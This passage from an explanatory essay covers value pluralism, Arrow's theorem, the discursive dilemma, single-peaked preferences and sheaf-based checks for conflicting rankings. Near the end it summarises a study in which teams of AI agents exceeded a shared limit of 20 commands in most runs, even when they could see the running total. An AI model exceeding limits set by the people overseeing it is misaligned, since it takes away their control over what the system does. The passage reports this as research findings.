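Critics reply that no procedure is neutral about values. Somebody has to decide who gets a hearing, and a fair hearing can still end in a cruel decision. Hampshire accepted that the details depend on local custom and that existing institutions are often unfair. He defended the principle itself by arguing that a fanatic who refuses to listen to opponents is abandoning a method he relies on everywhere else. This shows that the fanatic is inconsistent, but many fanatics don't mind being inconsistent. It also doesn't settle who counts as a party, since someone might carefully consider both sides of every question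 that concerns their own group without thinking to consult neighbouring groups.

### Conflict between adversaries

Chantal Mouffe thinks that every consensus, even one reached through a hearing or another process of reasoning, reflects the power of some people over others and excludes somebody. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argued that democracies should try to turn enemies, who want to destroy each other, into adversaries, who fight over ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. This position is usually called *agonism*, from a Greek word for contest.

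Mouffe expects adversaries to share a commitment to liberty and equality, although they can disagree bitterly about what these words mean. The arrangement is supposed to last because defeats are temporary, so the losers can put their energy into the next campaign. At Devils Tower, the voluntary closure left other disputes unresolved. Some Lakota leaders have since asked the government to rename the place Bear Lodge, and some Wyoming politicians have tried to block the change.

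Andrew Knops and other critics argue that this position is unstable. If the parties share principles, it's unclear why they could never reach a rational agreement. If they don't, it's unclear why enemies would become adversaries. Bianchin adds that someone who sees only power behind arguments has no rational basis for criticizing society and can only count votes.

Mouffe can answer Knops's first point by saying that people can share a vocabulary without agreeing. Two people may both believe in equality and still argue about it all their lives, because one means equal treatment and the other means equal influence. She says much less about how an enemy becomes an adversary, which is probably what people in a violent country would most want to know.

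### Terms of peace

In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), John Gray distinguished two ideas of toleration. One treats toleration as a route to agreement about the best way of life. The other, which Gray preferred, treats it as a means for different ways of life to coexist. Its aim is a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that the parties accept because they prefer peace to conflict. They don't need to share a theory of justice, and the arrangement doesn't have to be liberal, though Gray thought any legitimate government has to meet some minimum standards. He expected most groups to have a reason to accept such terms, because nearly every way of life goes better in peacetime.

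Rawls had already argued that an agreement based on interests alone depends on lucky circumstances. His standard example was sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants, who both believed that a ruler should enforce the true religion. Each side tolerated the other only because it had to, and would have stopped if it had become strong enough.

Suppose a group values a truce at 60, imposing its own rules at 100 and living under the other side's rules at 0. Fighting reduces the value of either outcome by 20. If the group's chance of winning is p, fighting is worth 100p − 20, which is more than 60 when p is above 0.8. So the truce holds while the sides are evenly matched and fails when one of them becomes dominant. Now suppose the group also believes the terms are just and values keeping them for that reason at another 25. The truce is then worth 85 and a certain victory only 80, so no change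 in the balance of power would tempt the group to fight.

Defenders of modus vivendi can use the same numbers. If trade and intermarriage raised the value of the truce from 60 to 75, the group would fight only if its chance of winning were better than 95%, even if it had no moral commitment to the terms. The parties can also renegotiate as their strength changes. Moral commitments aren't permanent either. According to Bianchin, Ferrara criticizes Rawls for assuming that societies move only from conflict to truce to consensus, when seemingly settled matters can become controversial again. Rawls's charge therefore shows that a modus vivendi is more fragile than an overlapping consensus that people really hold, but not that every truce is about to collapse.

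The June closure doesn't look like a pure modus vivendi, since the tribes can't punish climbers who ignore it. Most of the climbers who stay away must have some other motive, such as respect, habit or a wish for other climbers' approval.

### Bargaining without a common description

Muldoon's proposal keeps the idea of a deal but drops the assumption that the parties see the same situation. They may sort the world into different categories, so that one group sees a sacred place where another sees a climbing route. In Scott's account, Muldoon objects to giving everyone the same package of rights and public goods, because groups would often happily give up some of one thing for more of another. The Lakota believer might make large concessions elsewhere in return for quiet during important rituals.

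A group would first say what it wants to try and what it would give in return. If enough others support the idea, the state funds a small trial, which may attract wider support if it goes well. Muldoon adds that every party must end up better off by its own standards than under the alternative, and that groups should benefit in proportion to what they contribute. He expects such bargains to last because everyone gains from them, and because people who gain from their neighbours' differences have a reason to welcome those differences.

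In the symposium, Fred D'Agostino doubts that groups who detest each other will negotiate, because each may count the other's success as a loss in itself. Cynthia Stark argues that a bargain gives people prudential reasons to comply but no moral justification. Her objection matters less if the aim is only practical coherence.

Arnold Farr's objection is harder to set aside. He argues that bargaining assumes a level playing field and treats a demand for redress like any other demand. Devils Tower illustrates the problem. In an 1868 treaty, the United States recognized the surrounding country as unceded Indian territory, and in 1877 it took the land. Asking the Lakota to make concessions elsewhere in exchange for a June without climbing treats that seizure as a fair starting point. Farr allows that Muldoon's process could distinguish between the two kinds of demand. But then the parties would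 have to agree on which demands are for redress, and Muldoon's view would need much more common ground than it first appeared to.

Gaus, who was sympathetic to the project, found a related difficulty. Muldoon describes society as discovering better arrangements through experiment, but explorers need some agreement about the landscape and what counts as a discovery. If the Lakota see a quiet June as a success and a guide sees it as a month's lost business, someone still has to decide whether the trial worked.

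### Who agreed to the rules for disagreeing?

All these positions leave something for everyone to accept, and people can disagree about that as well. The resulting objection to polycentric coherence goes like this:

1. Groups that disagree about values need a rule for handling their disagreements.
2. They can also disagree about that rule.
3. So they need another rule for handling disagreements about the first one, and they can disagree about that too.
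4. The series stops only if everyone accepts some rule or somebody imposes one.
5. So polycentric coherence depends on either a global agreement or force.

Public reason faces a special case of this problem. It requires rules to be acceptable to everyone they apply to, and critics ask whether that requirement is itself acceptable to everyone. Some defenders answer that it doesn't have to be, because it is a test for uses of power and not itself a use of power. Others say it is acceptable to everyone. But as the philosopher David Estlund pointed out, a principle can pass its own test too easily. For example, the principle that a moral rule is valid only if Albert endorses it passes its own test if Albert endorses it.

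Citizens can also agree that laws must be publicly justified but disagree about which laws are. *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification* argues that citizens should be guided by the correct view of public justification, even if some of them don't think the resulting laws are publicly justified. This ends the regress, but only by relying on the correctness of a view that not everyone accepts.

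A convergence theorist can answer the regress objection by saying that people may accept the final rule for different reasons. A Lakota elder and a climbing guide might both accept a court's ruling, she because her nation has sometimes won there and he because he believes in the rule of law. This reduces the global agreement required but doesn't remove it, since people still need a common rule even if they don't need common values.

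Another reply is that the shared core can change. Rawls said in 1997 that political liberalism doesn't fix public reason permanently, and that new conceptions have to be able to enter because otherwise the claims of new groups might go unheard. This is a good answer to the fear that a single agreement will bind people forever, but it doesn't stop the regress. People still need some way to decide on the changes, and some version of the core has to be in force at any given time.

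The most convincing reply is that practice comes before justification. Children learn to take turns years before they could defend the rule, and most adults obey courts without a theory of why they should. Rawls similarly treated a democracy's institutions as a stock of ideas that citizens already share implicitly. People who already follow a common procedure don't need to justify it before using it, so the regress never starts. The weakness is that a practice may have begun in conquest. American courts have authority over Devils Tower because the United States took the land, and people's use of those courts today doesn't show that the Lakota had a fair say in setting them up. So this reply explains how groups can coordinate, but not whether they should be content with the result.

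Step 5 also doesn't follow from step 4. The people in each dispute need a way to settle it that they all accept, but this doesn't mean that everybody must accept the same way. Two climbing clubs might take a quarrel over bolts to a national federation, while two Lakota families take theirs to an elder, and neither pair has to recognize the other's authority. A society can settle many of its disputes like this without any global agreement.

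It can't get all the way if some disputes, like the one over P, Q and R, involve everyone at once.

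## Why not combine everyone's values into one ranking?

When a dispute involves everyone at once, a vote is the obvious thing to try. Suppose the hospital network asks three doctors to each rank patients P, Q and R for the bed.

| Doctor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | R |
| 2 | Q | R | P |
| 3 | R | P | Q |

Doctors 1 and 3 rank P above Q, doctors 1 and 2 rank Q above R, and doctors 2 and 3 rank R above P. The majority therefore prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P, each by two votes to one. This is the same cycle that the boards' rulings formed, even though each doctor's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785.

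Whichever patient gets the bed, two of the three doctors would have preferred the same other patient. The doctors could vote between two patients and then between the winner and the third, but the patient left out of the first vote would always get the bed, so whoever sets the order could choose the winner. If the first vote is between P and Q, P wins and then loses to R. If it is between Q and R, Q wins and then loses to P.

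With three voters, three options and no ties, there are 216 possible combinations of rankings, and 12 of them produce a cycle. If every ranking were equally likely, cycles would become more likely as the number of voters or options grew. But people's preferences aren't random, and *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) cites several authors who argue that majority cycles are rare in practice. So Condorcet's example might seem to be an occasional fault in one voting method that a better method would fix.

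### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. Instead of testing voting methods one by one, he listed conditions that a good method should meet and asked which methods meet them all. Suppose there are at least two people, but finitely many, and at least three options. Each person ranks all the options, possibly with ties. An aggregation rule turns these rankings into one collective result. In the modern version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out, the conditions are:

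- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the result always ranks all the options, perhaps with ties, and never contains a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone ranks one option strictly above another, so does the collective ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if people's rankings of two options against each other stay the same, the collective ranking of those two stays the same, whatever people think of the other options.
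- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever everybody else prefers.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails only social ordering, and copying doctor 1's ranking fails only non-dictatorship. Arrow regarded the conditions as value judgments rather than self-evident truths, so someone can accept the proof and still reject one of the conditions.

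*Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002) outlines the standard proof, which is about decisive groups. A group is *decisive* for P over Q if the collective ranking puts P above Q whenever everyone in the group does.

1. Power over one pair spreads to every pair. Suppose a group gets P above Q even when everyone else ranks Q above P. Let its members rank P above Q above R, and let everyone else put Q above both P and R. The collective ranking puts P above Q because of the group, and Q above R because everybody does, so it must put P above R. By independence, only people's rankings of P against R can matter to that result, and the outsiders could have ranked those two either way. So the group is decisive for P over R, and similar steps cover every other pair.
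2. A decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group. Split it into halves A and B. Let A rank P, Q, R in that order, let B rank Q, R, P, and let everyone else rank R, P, Q. Both halves put Q above R, so the collective ranking does too. If it also puts Q above P, then B has got its way against everyone else, and by step 1 B is decisive for every pair. If it doesn't, then P is at least level with Q and therefore above R, which only A wanted, so A is decisive.
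3. By weak Pareto, the group containing everyone is decisive. Step 2 shrinks it again and again until one person is left, and that person is a dictator.

Step 2 uses Condorcet's pattern, with two halves of a group and the outsiders in place of the three doctors. Step 3 works because the number of people is finite, since otherwise the shrinking might never end. (There are also geometric proofs. Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol (2022), in *A Combinatorial Topology Approach to Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, prove the case of two voters and three options by counting how often a closed curve winds around a point.)

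### Three judges and a contract

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, but groups also have to agree on reasons. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable exactly when there was a valid contract (p) and he broke it (q).

| Judge | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

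Suppose a court must find a defendant liable if, and only if, p and q are both true. Each judge can be consistent even though a majority accepts p, a majority accepts q, and a majority rejects "p and q". The court will then find him not liable if it votes directly on the verdict, but liable if it votes on p and q separately and draws the conclusion from those votes. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in courts. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) call it the *discursive dilemma*, because it can arise in any group that tries to reason together.

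They also give a more extreme case, in which three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these three premises, so a two-to-one majority accepts each premise, yet all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

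List and Pettit proved that other voting rules run into the same trouble. Suppose two or more people judge p, q, "p and q" and its negation, and perhaps other propositions as well. Each person's judgments are complete (they accept every proposition or its negation), consistent (they never accept both) and deductively closed (they accept whatever on the list follows from what they have accepted). No rule can guarantee collective judgments with these three properties and also meet the following conditions:

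- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference who holds which judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the group decides every proposition in the same way, looking only at who accepts that proposition.

The three judges are enough to show why. Two of them accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both". Anonymity and systematicity require the court to treat these three propositions alike. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to accept "p and q". But that implies p, which it has rejected.

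The argument depends heavily on systematicity, which List and Pettit concede is more controversial than the other two conditions. For example, a court might reasonably treat a finding of fact differently from a verdict.

### What the ways out cost

One way around Arrow's theorem is to collect more than rankings. Suppose the doctors score the patients. Doctor 1 gives P 10, Q 6 and R 0, doctor 2 gives Q 10, R 4 and P 0, and doctor 3 gives R 10, P 7 and Q 0. Their rankings are the same as before, but the totals are 17 for P, 16 for Q and 14 for R, so there is no cycle and P gets the bed.

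But if doctor 2 had scored out of 20, with the same opinions, Q would have won with 26. Adding scores makes sense only if a point means the same thing to everyone. Arrow thought comparing how much things matter to different people was meaningless. That seems too strong, since most of us can tell that a broken leg matters more to one person than a lost umbrella does to another. It's much harder to say how much weight to give fairness to someone who has waited a year against someone else's chance of recovery. Whoever sets those weights is making a value judgment, quite possibly one that some of the boards reject.

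Another option is to drop independence. Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed giving each option points for its place in every voter's ranking, for example 2 for first, 1 for second and 0 for last. In the doctors' case, all three patients get 3 points, so the cycle is replaced by a tie that somebody still has to break.

Borda's method has a less obvious flaw. Suppose three of five doctors rank P first, Q second and R third, and the other two rank Q first, P second and R third. P gets 8 points and Q gets 7. But if those two move P below R, P falls to 6 and Q wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether P is better than Q. Doctors who favour Q can therefore help Q by pretending to think badly of P.

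Some theorists would drop or weaken the independence of irrelevant alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerry Mackie argues that the word "irrelevant" is misleading. In the 2000 American presidential election, independence would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to compare Al Gore with George W. Bush, even though Nader was on the ballot. Maskin (2024) argues in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* that independence is unjustifiably strong, and that the impossibility disappears under a suitably modified version. The political scientist Iain McLean would keep independence because rules without it are so easy to manipulate.

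A group can also accept an incomplete ranking, placing one patient above another only when every doctor agrees. This never produces a cycle, and a value pluralist might say it is more honest, since some options may have no correct order. But in the case of P, Q and R, the doctors don't all agree on the order of any two patients, so the ranking is empty and doesn't help the nurse decide. Any doctor can also block the ranking of any pair by disagreeing, which favours whatever happens by default.

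Treating the unranked options as tied doesn't help much. Allan Gibbard proved that if ties need not be transitive (P can tie with Q, and Q with R, without P tying with R), the only rules that meet Arrow's other conditions are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, some group gets its way whenever its members agree, and each member can block any strict preference that goes against their own. Under the unanimity rule, everyone belongs to the oligarchy.

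A group can avoid contradicting itself without requiring unanimity if it accepts only judgments that a large enough majority supports. For k propositions, not counting their negations, that means more than (k − 1)/k of the members. With three propositions, fewer than a third of the members reject each accepted one, so at least one person accepts them all, and that person is consistent. But the required majority rises quickly with the number of propositions. With ten, each needs more than 90% support. The three judges would have to be unanimous, and they don't all agree on any of the propositions.

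List and Pettit also discuss giving some propositions priority. The court could vote on p and q and let the verdict follow, which is consistent but breaks systematicity. Under the same method, the workers would have to buy a guard that they all think isn't worth the money. People may also disagree about which propositions are the premises. Someone who is sure that a verdict would be monstrous may reasonably reject a premise that leads to it.

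### Black's single-peaked preferences

The last way out is to drop unrestricted domain and hope that the troublesome combinations of rankings don't occur. In 1948, before Arrow's theorem, Duncan Black found that majority cycles can't occur if preferences are *single-peaked*. This means the options can be arranged in a line so that everyone has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction.

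Five neighbours have to decide when music should stop. Two want nine o'clock, one wants ten, one wants eleven and one wants midnight, and each prefers times closer to their favourite. The median neighbour wants ten, with two neighbours wanting an earlier time and two a later one. If they vote between ten and a later time, she and the two who want nine choose ten. If they vote between ten and an earlier time, she and the two who want a later time choose ten. Ten therefore beats every alternative, although four of the five neighbours would have preferred another time.

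Black proved that when the number of voters is odd and preferences are single-peaked, majority voting always gives a proper ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. Majority voting then meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain. An even number of voters can produce ties, but adding a fixed "phantom" vote resolves them.

Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the three doctors' rankings are not single-peaked, no matter how the patients are lined up. If three options are in a line and everyone's preferences are single-peaked, the middle option can't be anyone's last choice. But each of the three patients is some doctor's last choice, so none of them can go in the middle.

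A similar result holds for judgments. Majority voting gives consistent results if the members of a group can stand in a single line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of people, the person in the middle is in the majority on every question, so the group's judgments match that person's.

However, nobody can order people to have single-peaked preferences. People are most likely to have them when they disagree about how much of one thing there should be. If the neighbours also had to decide how loud the music could be, one might accept an earlier finish in exchange for more volume and another might refuse, and their rankings of the combined options might not be single-peaked along any line. After surveying many economic problems, Le Breton and Weymark report that some version of Arrow's theorem typically holds unless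 the options lie on one dimension and preferences are single-peaked. The patients differ in need, expected benefit and waiting time, so the doctors' rankings are unlikely to be single-peaked along one line.

### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

Talking might help even if it doesn't bring people to the same answer. *Two Concepts of Agreement* (List, 2002) distinguishes substantive agreement, in which people have the same preferences or views, from *meta-agreement*, in which they agree on what the dispute is about. The neighbours have meta-agreement if they all see the question as how late is too late, even if they favour different times.

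List and his colleagues give the example of energy policy. People might start with a jumble of opinions about coal, gas and wind power. As they talk, they might come to see the choice as a trade-off between low cost and a clean environment. They would also need to learn where each option lies on that scale. The example assumes that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but more expensive, and gas is in between, though the relative costs have changed since. Finally, each person would choose a favourite point on the scale and rank the options by their distance from it. Their preferences would then be single-peaked, even though some of them still wanted coal and others wind.

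List thinks that placing the options on a scale is often a factual matter, and that ranking them by distance mostly requires consistency. Agreeing on the scale is harder, because people must agree on which consideration matters. But not everyone has to agree. He cites earlier work suggesting that cycles are unlikely even if only about 75% of people have preferences that fit a common line.

List, Luskin and colleagues tested the idea with nine deliberative polls, which covered 13 issues. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups with neutral moderators, question competing experts and then answer the same questions again. Six polls were about electricity in Texas. The other three were about an Australian republic, the British monarchy, and New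 Haven's airport and tax revenue sharing. Between 132 and 343 people ranked the options on each issue.

For each issue, the researchers found the line that fitted the most people and recorded the share whose rankings were single-peaked on it. On average, this share rose by 10 percentage points. It rose by 14 points on the seven issues that had received little public attention and by 12 on the three that had received a moderate amount, but it didn't rise on the three prominent ones. The largest increase was on revenue sharing in New Haven, from 52% to 80%. Among participants who knew more at the end, the share rose by 15 points on average, compared with 5 for the rest.

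The researchers measured substantive agreement by how concentrated people's first choices were, and it rose on only four of the 13 issues. In one Texas poll, 69% of those with a clear first choice initially chose new wind or solar plants. Afterwards the most popular choice was conservation, with 51%. Yet the share of participants whose rankings fitted a common line rose from 41% to 56%, so more people's rankings can come to fit a common line even as people agree less about the best option.

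This is good evidence that discussion can make preferences more orderly, and an experiment in New Haven strengthens it. Half of the participants discussed the airport first and the other half revenue sharing. In both groups, most of the change on revenue sharing came while they were discussing it.

It is weaker evidence of meta-agreement, because the researchers measured the pattern of people's rankings, not how people thought about the issue. In the Texas poll just described, the best-fitting line ran from fossil fuels to wind and solar, then conservation, then buying electricity from elsewhere, and it isn't obvious what that order measures. Participants might also have copied the rankings of politicians they trusted, though the larger changes among better-informed people suggest this isn't the whole explanation. The polls also don't show deliberation removing an actual cycle, because every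 issue already had an option that no other could beat by a majority before the weekend began.

Discussion can also create cyclical group preferences. In the computer simulations Rafiee Rad and Roy describe in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, deliberation tended to do this when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions.

Some critics think that meta-agreement is hostile to pluralism, because it asks people to give up their own way of seeing the question. If everyone at Devils Tower treated the dispute as being about how many days a year to close the rock to climbers, a vote would probably avoid a cycle. But someone who thinks climbing a sacred place is wrong on any day would have lost something important before the voting started. This objection is strongest where groups sort the world into different categories, and much weaker for the neighbours,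 who all mean the same thing by ten o'clock.

### When nobody needs a collective result

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can guarantee a collective ranking in every possible case while meeting the theorem's other conditions. The political scientist William Riker took this to undermine the idea of democracy as government by the will of the people. But a majority can still have a consistent view in some cases, and people with different values often don't need a collective ranking to live together.

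Both impossibility theorems concern one collective result on a common list of questions. If one town sets its library's hours and another sets its swimming pool's hours, nobody has to rank every combination of the two, so the theorems don't apply. The towns lose very little by not having such a ranking, because the pool's hours hardly affect the library.

The cost is higher when the questions depend on each other. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, votes in June to spend more on defence, and has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Suppose three separate committees made these decisions, and the third voted against any cuts. Each committee could faithfully follow its own majority and the party would still have a budget that didn't add up, unless it was willing to borrow. (Letting people decide even their own private affairs can clash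 with what everyone prefers, as Amartya Sen showed. A later section covers his result.)

The hospital network could make its questions more separate by giving each board some beds of its own. Board 1 would fill its beds by need, board 2 by expected benefit and board 3 by waiting time, and nobody would have to rank P, Q and R against each other. But a very sick patient might wait while board 3 admitted someone with a mild complaint. The boards would also still have to decide collectively how many beds each of them got.

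## Can local views agree wherever they meet and still not form a whole?

If the hospital's boards have to decide something together, it helps to know beforehand whether their rulings can be combined. Comparing the boards two at a time is the obvious check, but it misses their conflict. A proof of only a few lines shows that no single ranking contains all three rulings, and a more general version can find the same kind of conflict in networks too large to check by eye.

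### A sheaf on a network

A *sheaf* is a mathematical structure for keeping track of information that is spread over many places. Suppose Ana and Ben are reviewing papers for a conference. Ana has read papers A, B and C, and Ben has read B, C and D. A sheaf on this small network has three parts:

- Each node, here a reviewer, has a set of possible data, its *stalk*. Ana's stalk contains the six ways of ranking A, B and C.
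- Each link also has a stalk. The link between Ana and Ben has the two ways of ranking B and C, the papers they have both read.
- Each end of a link has a *restriction map*, which turns data at the node into data at the link. Here it just deletes the papers that the other reviewer hasn't read. If Ana ranks A over B over C, her restriction is B over C.

A *global section* is a choice of one item from every node's stalk so that the items at the two ends of every link match after restriction. If Ben ranks B over C over D, his ranking and Ana's form a global section.

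This is the order sheaf from Sargsyan's preprint, in its July 2026 revision. In general, source v sees a set of options Aᵥ and gives a strict ranking σᵥ of them. Two sources u and v can have a link if they see some of the same options. The *obstruction locus* is the set of links where the two rankings disagree on the shared options:

Ω = { links uv : σᵤ and σᵥ rank Aᵤ ∩ Aᵥ differently }

The rankings form a global section exactly when Ω is empty.

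Suppose a third reviewer, Cleo, ranks C over D over A. She agrees with Ben about C and D but disagrees with Ana about A and C. The obstruction locus contains only the link between Ana and Cleo, so the organisers know which two people to talk to. If Cleo moved A to the top of her list, all three reviewers' rankings would fit the order A, B, C, D.

### The proof for the three boards

Board 1 puts need above expected benefit, board 2 puts expected benefit above waiting time, and board 3 puts waiting time above need.

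1. Boards 1 and 2 share only expected benefit, boards 2 and 3 share only waiting time, and boards 3 and 1 share only need.
2. There is only one way to rank a single item, so the two ends of every link match. The obstruction locus is empty, and the rulings form a global section.
3. Suppose some ranking contained all three rulings. It would put need above expected benefit and expected benefit above waiting time, so it would put need above waiting time.
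4. But board 3 puts waiting time above need. No ranking can do both, so no ranking contains all three rulings.

The name "global section" is therefore a little misleading. When every two sources that share options are linked, a global section guarantees that the sources fit together in pairs, but not that they all fit together as a whole.

Sargsyan detects the problem by *merging* nodes. A merged node covers every consideration the original nodes covered, and its stalk contains only the rankings that agree with all of theirs. Merging boards 1 and 2 leaves one ranking: need, then expected benefit, then waiting time. The merged board shares two considerations with board 3 but ranks them in the opposite order, so the hidden conflict appears on a link. Merging all three boards leaves an empty stalk. The order of merging doesn't matter, because the final stalk depends only on which rulings went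 into it.

### A test for cycles

A merged stalk is empty exactly when the sources' comparisons contain a cycle. The following method looks for one:

1. Write down every option.
2. For each source, draw an arrow from each option to the next one down in its ranking.
3. Find an option with no arrow pointing to it. Put it next in the common ranking, and erase it along with its arrows.
4. Repeat step 3. If every option goes, the result is a common ranking. If some are left and each has an arrow pointing to it, no common ranking exists.

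Step 4 is right because the leftover options must contain a cycle, and no ranking can contain one. Each leftover option has an arrow from another leftover option, and there are finitely many, so following the arrows backwards from any of them eventually returns to an option already visited. With the three boards, the method stops immediately because each consideration has an arrow from another.

Sargsyan's own version searches for a cycle directly. Its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of options, |A|, times the number of sources, |P|, or O(|A| · |P|). With 12 options and five sources, the test took about a millisecond. Sargsyan estimates that trying all 479,001,600 possible rankings of those options would take 2.7 minutes.

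### Three doctors instead of three boards

In Condorcet's example, each of the three doctors ranked all three patients, and any two doctors disagree about at least one pair of patients. All three links between the doctors are therefore in the obstruction locus, whereas none of the links between the boards are.

Merging can hide the doctors' conflict. If doctors 1 and 2 merge, their stalk is empty, because no ranking agrees with both of them. That leaves nothing to compare with doctor 3's ranking, and Sargsyan doesn't count such a link as obstructed. The number of obstructed links falls from three to zero, although no doctor has changed their mind. A hospital that measured conflict by counting disputes between departments could likewise improve its figures by merging the departments that disagreed.

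When linked sources all rank the same options, an empty obstruction locus means their rankings are identical. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so the chance that three sources ranking at random all agree is 1/6 × 1/6, or about 2.8%. Sargsyan's 200,000 simulated trials gave the same figure, which fell to about 0.46% with four sources.

If the three boards instead each ruled at random on one pair, two of the eight possible combinations of rulings would be cycles, one in each direction. The links would always match, but a quarter of the time there would be no common ranking. Neither figure is much evidence about real groups, whose rankings aren't random.

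### What the method leaves to judgment

Sargsyan admits nobody needs a sheaf to compare two rankings, but says one is more useful for following a conflict as sources merge. I'd add that the cycle test doesn't need a sheaf either, since programmers use the same kind of test to order tasks when some depend on others. The preprint suggests the construction also works for incomplete rankings and logically connected judgments, but its experiments cover only strict rankings.

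Mathematicians often use sheaves together with cohomology, a set of algebraic tools that can detect when local data fail to fit together globally. Cohomology doesn't explain the boards' conflict, because Sargsyan's measure only counts mismatched links, and the higher-order obstructions that cohomology might have found are always zero in this construction. Detecting the conflict therefore requires the cycle test.

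The choice of links is also a modelling decision. A link can require two sources to agree only about options they share, and whoever sets up the network may leave the link out. If one reviewer ranks papers by originality and another ranks the same papers by rigour, their rankings conflict only if the reviewers were supposed to answer the same question. When the sources are groups with different values, choosing the links means deciding what the groups must agree on, and the mathematics can't determine that.

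The cycle test also treats every comparison as equally firm. HodgeRank, an older method that Xiaoye Jiang and colleagues published in 2011, accounts for the size of each margin. Suppose nine doctors rank three patients. Four rank them P, Q, R; two rank them Q, R, P; and three rank them R, P, Q. Then P beats Q by 5 votes, Q beats R by 3, and R beats P by 1.

HodgeRank scores the patients so that the differences between their scores are as close as possible to these margins. Differences between scores always add up to zero around a loop, but the margins add up to 9. The best scores therefore put P 2 points above both Q and R, and miss each margin by 3. This separates the vote into a ranking, with P first and the other two tied, and a cyclic remainder that doesn't fit any ranking.

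HodgeRank adds the doctors' votes together, so the remainder shows which patients are in the cycle but not which doctors are responsible. The obstruction locus identifies the doctors who disagree, but not how strongly they disagree. Sargsyan points out that HodgeRank's results also depend on how someone turned the rankings into numbers.

HodgeRank would detect the boards' conflict, though. If each ruling counts as a margin of 1, the best-fitting scores for need, expected benefit and waiting time are all equal, so the margins are entirely remainder. It's also easy to tell which boards are involved, since only one board ruled on each pair.

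### Trees and loops

Whether comparing sources in pairs is enough depends on how they overlap. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), a preprint about teams of AI agents, uses a theorem from database theory. Roughly, pairwise agreement guarantees a consistent whole exactly when the overlaps form a tree, with no loops. If the hospital had only boards 1 and 2, pairwise agreement would therefore guarantee a consistent whole, but board 3 closes a loop and removes that guarantee.

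Checking larger groups doesn't solve the problem. If ten boards are arranged in a ring and each ranks its own consideration above the next board's, any nine of these preferences fit into one ranking, but all ten form a cycle. Heng proves more generally that for any group size, some sets of constraints pass every check of groups that size but can't all hold at once.

Adding a central office that compares its own view with each board's separately would make the conflict visible but wouldn't resolve it. The boards would then meet only through the office, so their overlaps would form a tree. But if the office ranks all three considerations, its ranking must contradict at least one board's.

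(Heng uses "sheaf" in a stricter and more traditional sense, in which pieces that match must come from exactly one whole. The boards' rulings match but come from no whole, so on this usage they show that the structure isn't a sheaf at all. The two preprints differ here only in their terminology.)

Loops also cause trouble when groups translate between each other's terms. In one of Heng's examples, a design team converts a beam's length from metres to millimetres for the fabrication team. The fabrication team converts it to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4, and the costing team converts the inches back to metres. Each step looks plausible, but a beam one metre long comes back as 1.016 metres.

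Heng looked for similar loops in public data. Computer programs had matched categories across seven vocabularies for describing academic conferences, two vocabularies at a time. In 23 of 45 sets of matches from 2018 to 2024, a chain of "same as" links made two categories from one vocabulary equivalent, although the problem did not appear in any single pair of vocabularies. In data from 2025, for example, some chains equated "author" with "author of paper".

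He then gave AI agents 40 matching tasks that contained a hidden conflict of this kind. When each agent saw only one pair of vocabularies, a conflict remained in nine of the combined results, and checking the pairs separately caught none of them. A check of the whole network caught all nine. But each agent asked to repair a conflict removed its own link. Together they removed 47 links to fix nine conflicts, and the matches became slightly less accurate. A single agent that saw everything left no conflicts.

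This is reasonable evidence that hidden loops occur in practice, but weak evidence about values, because the vocabularies only name things. The count also assumes that no vocabulary has two names for the same category, and the experiment used only one AI model. The single agent's success counts in favour of centralization, at least where one party can see everything.

Agents can also break a shared rule without any hidden loop. Heng gave teams of AI agents a joint limit of 20 commands, and they exceeded it in all five runs, although each agent had good reasons for its own commands. When the agents could see the running total, they still exceeded the limit in four of five runs. No team exceeded it when the system refused the 21st command, or when each agent had a fixed quota, much as each hospital board might have its own beds. Each version had only five runs, all on the same task, but the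 results suggest that knowing about a shared limit isn't enough if nobody has authority to enforce it.

### The shape of possible preferences

Topology, the study of shapes that can stretch but not tear, offers another account of why local agreement can fail to produce a whole. Suppose two friends want to choose a picnic spot on the shore of a round lake. They would like a rule with three properties:

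- *Continuity*: a small change in what either friend wants moves the picnic only slightly.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which friend wants which spot.
- *Unanimity*: if both want the same spot, they go there.

They could meet halfway along the shorter path between their favourite spots. But if they want opposite spots, both paths are equally long, and a tiny change of mind can move the picnic to the other side of the lake. No other rule works either:

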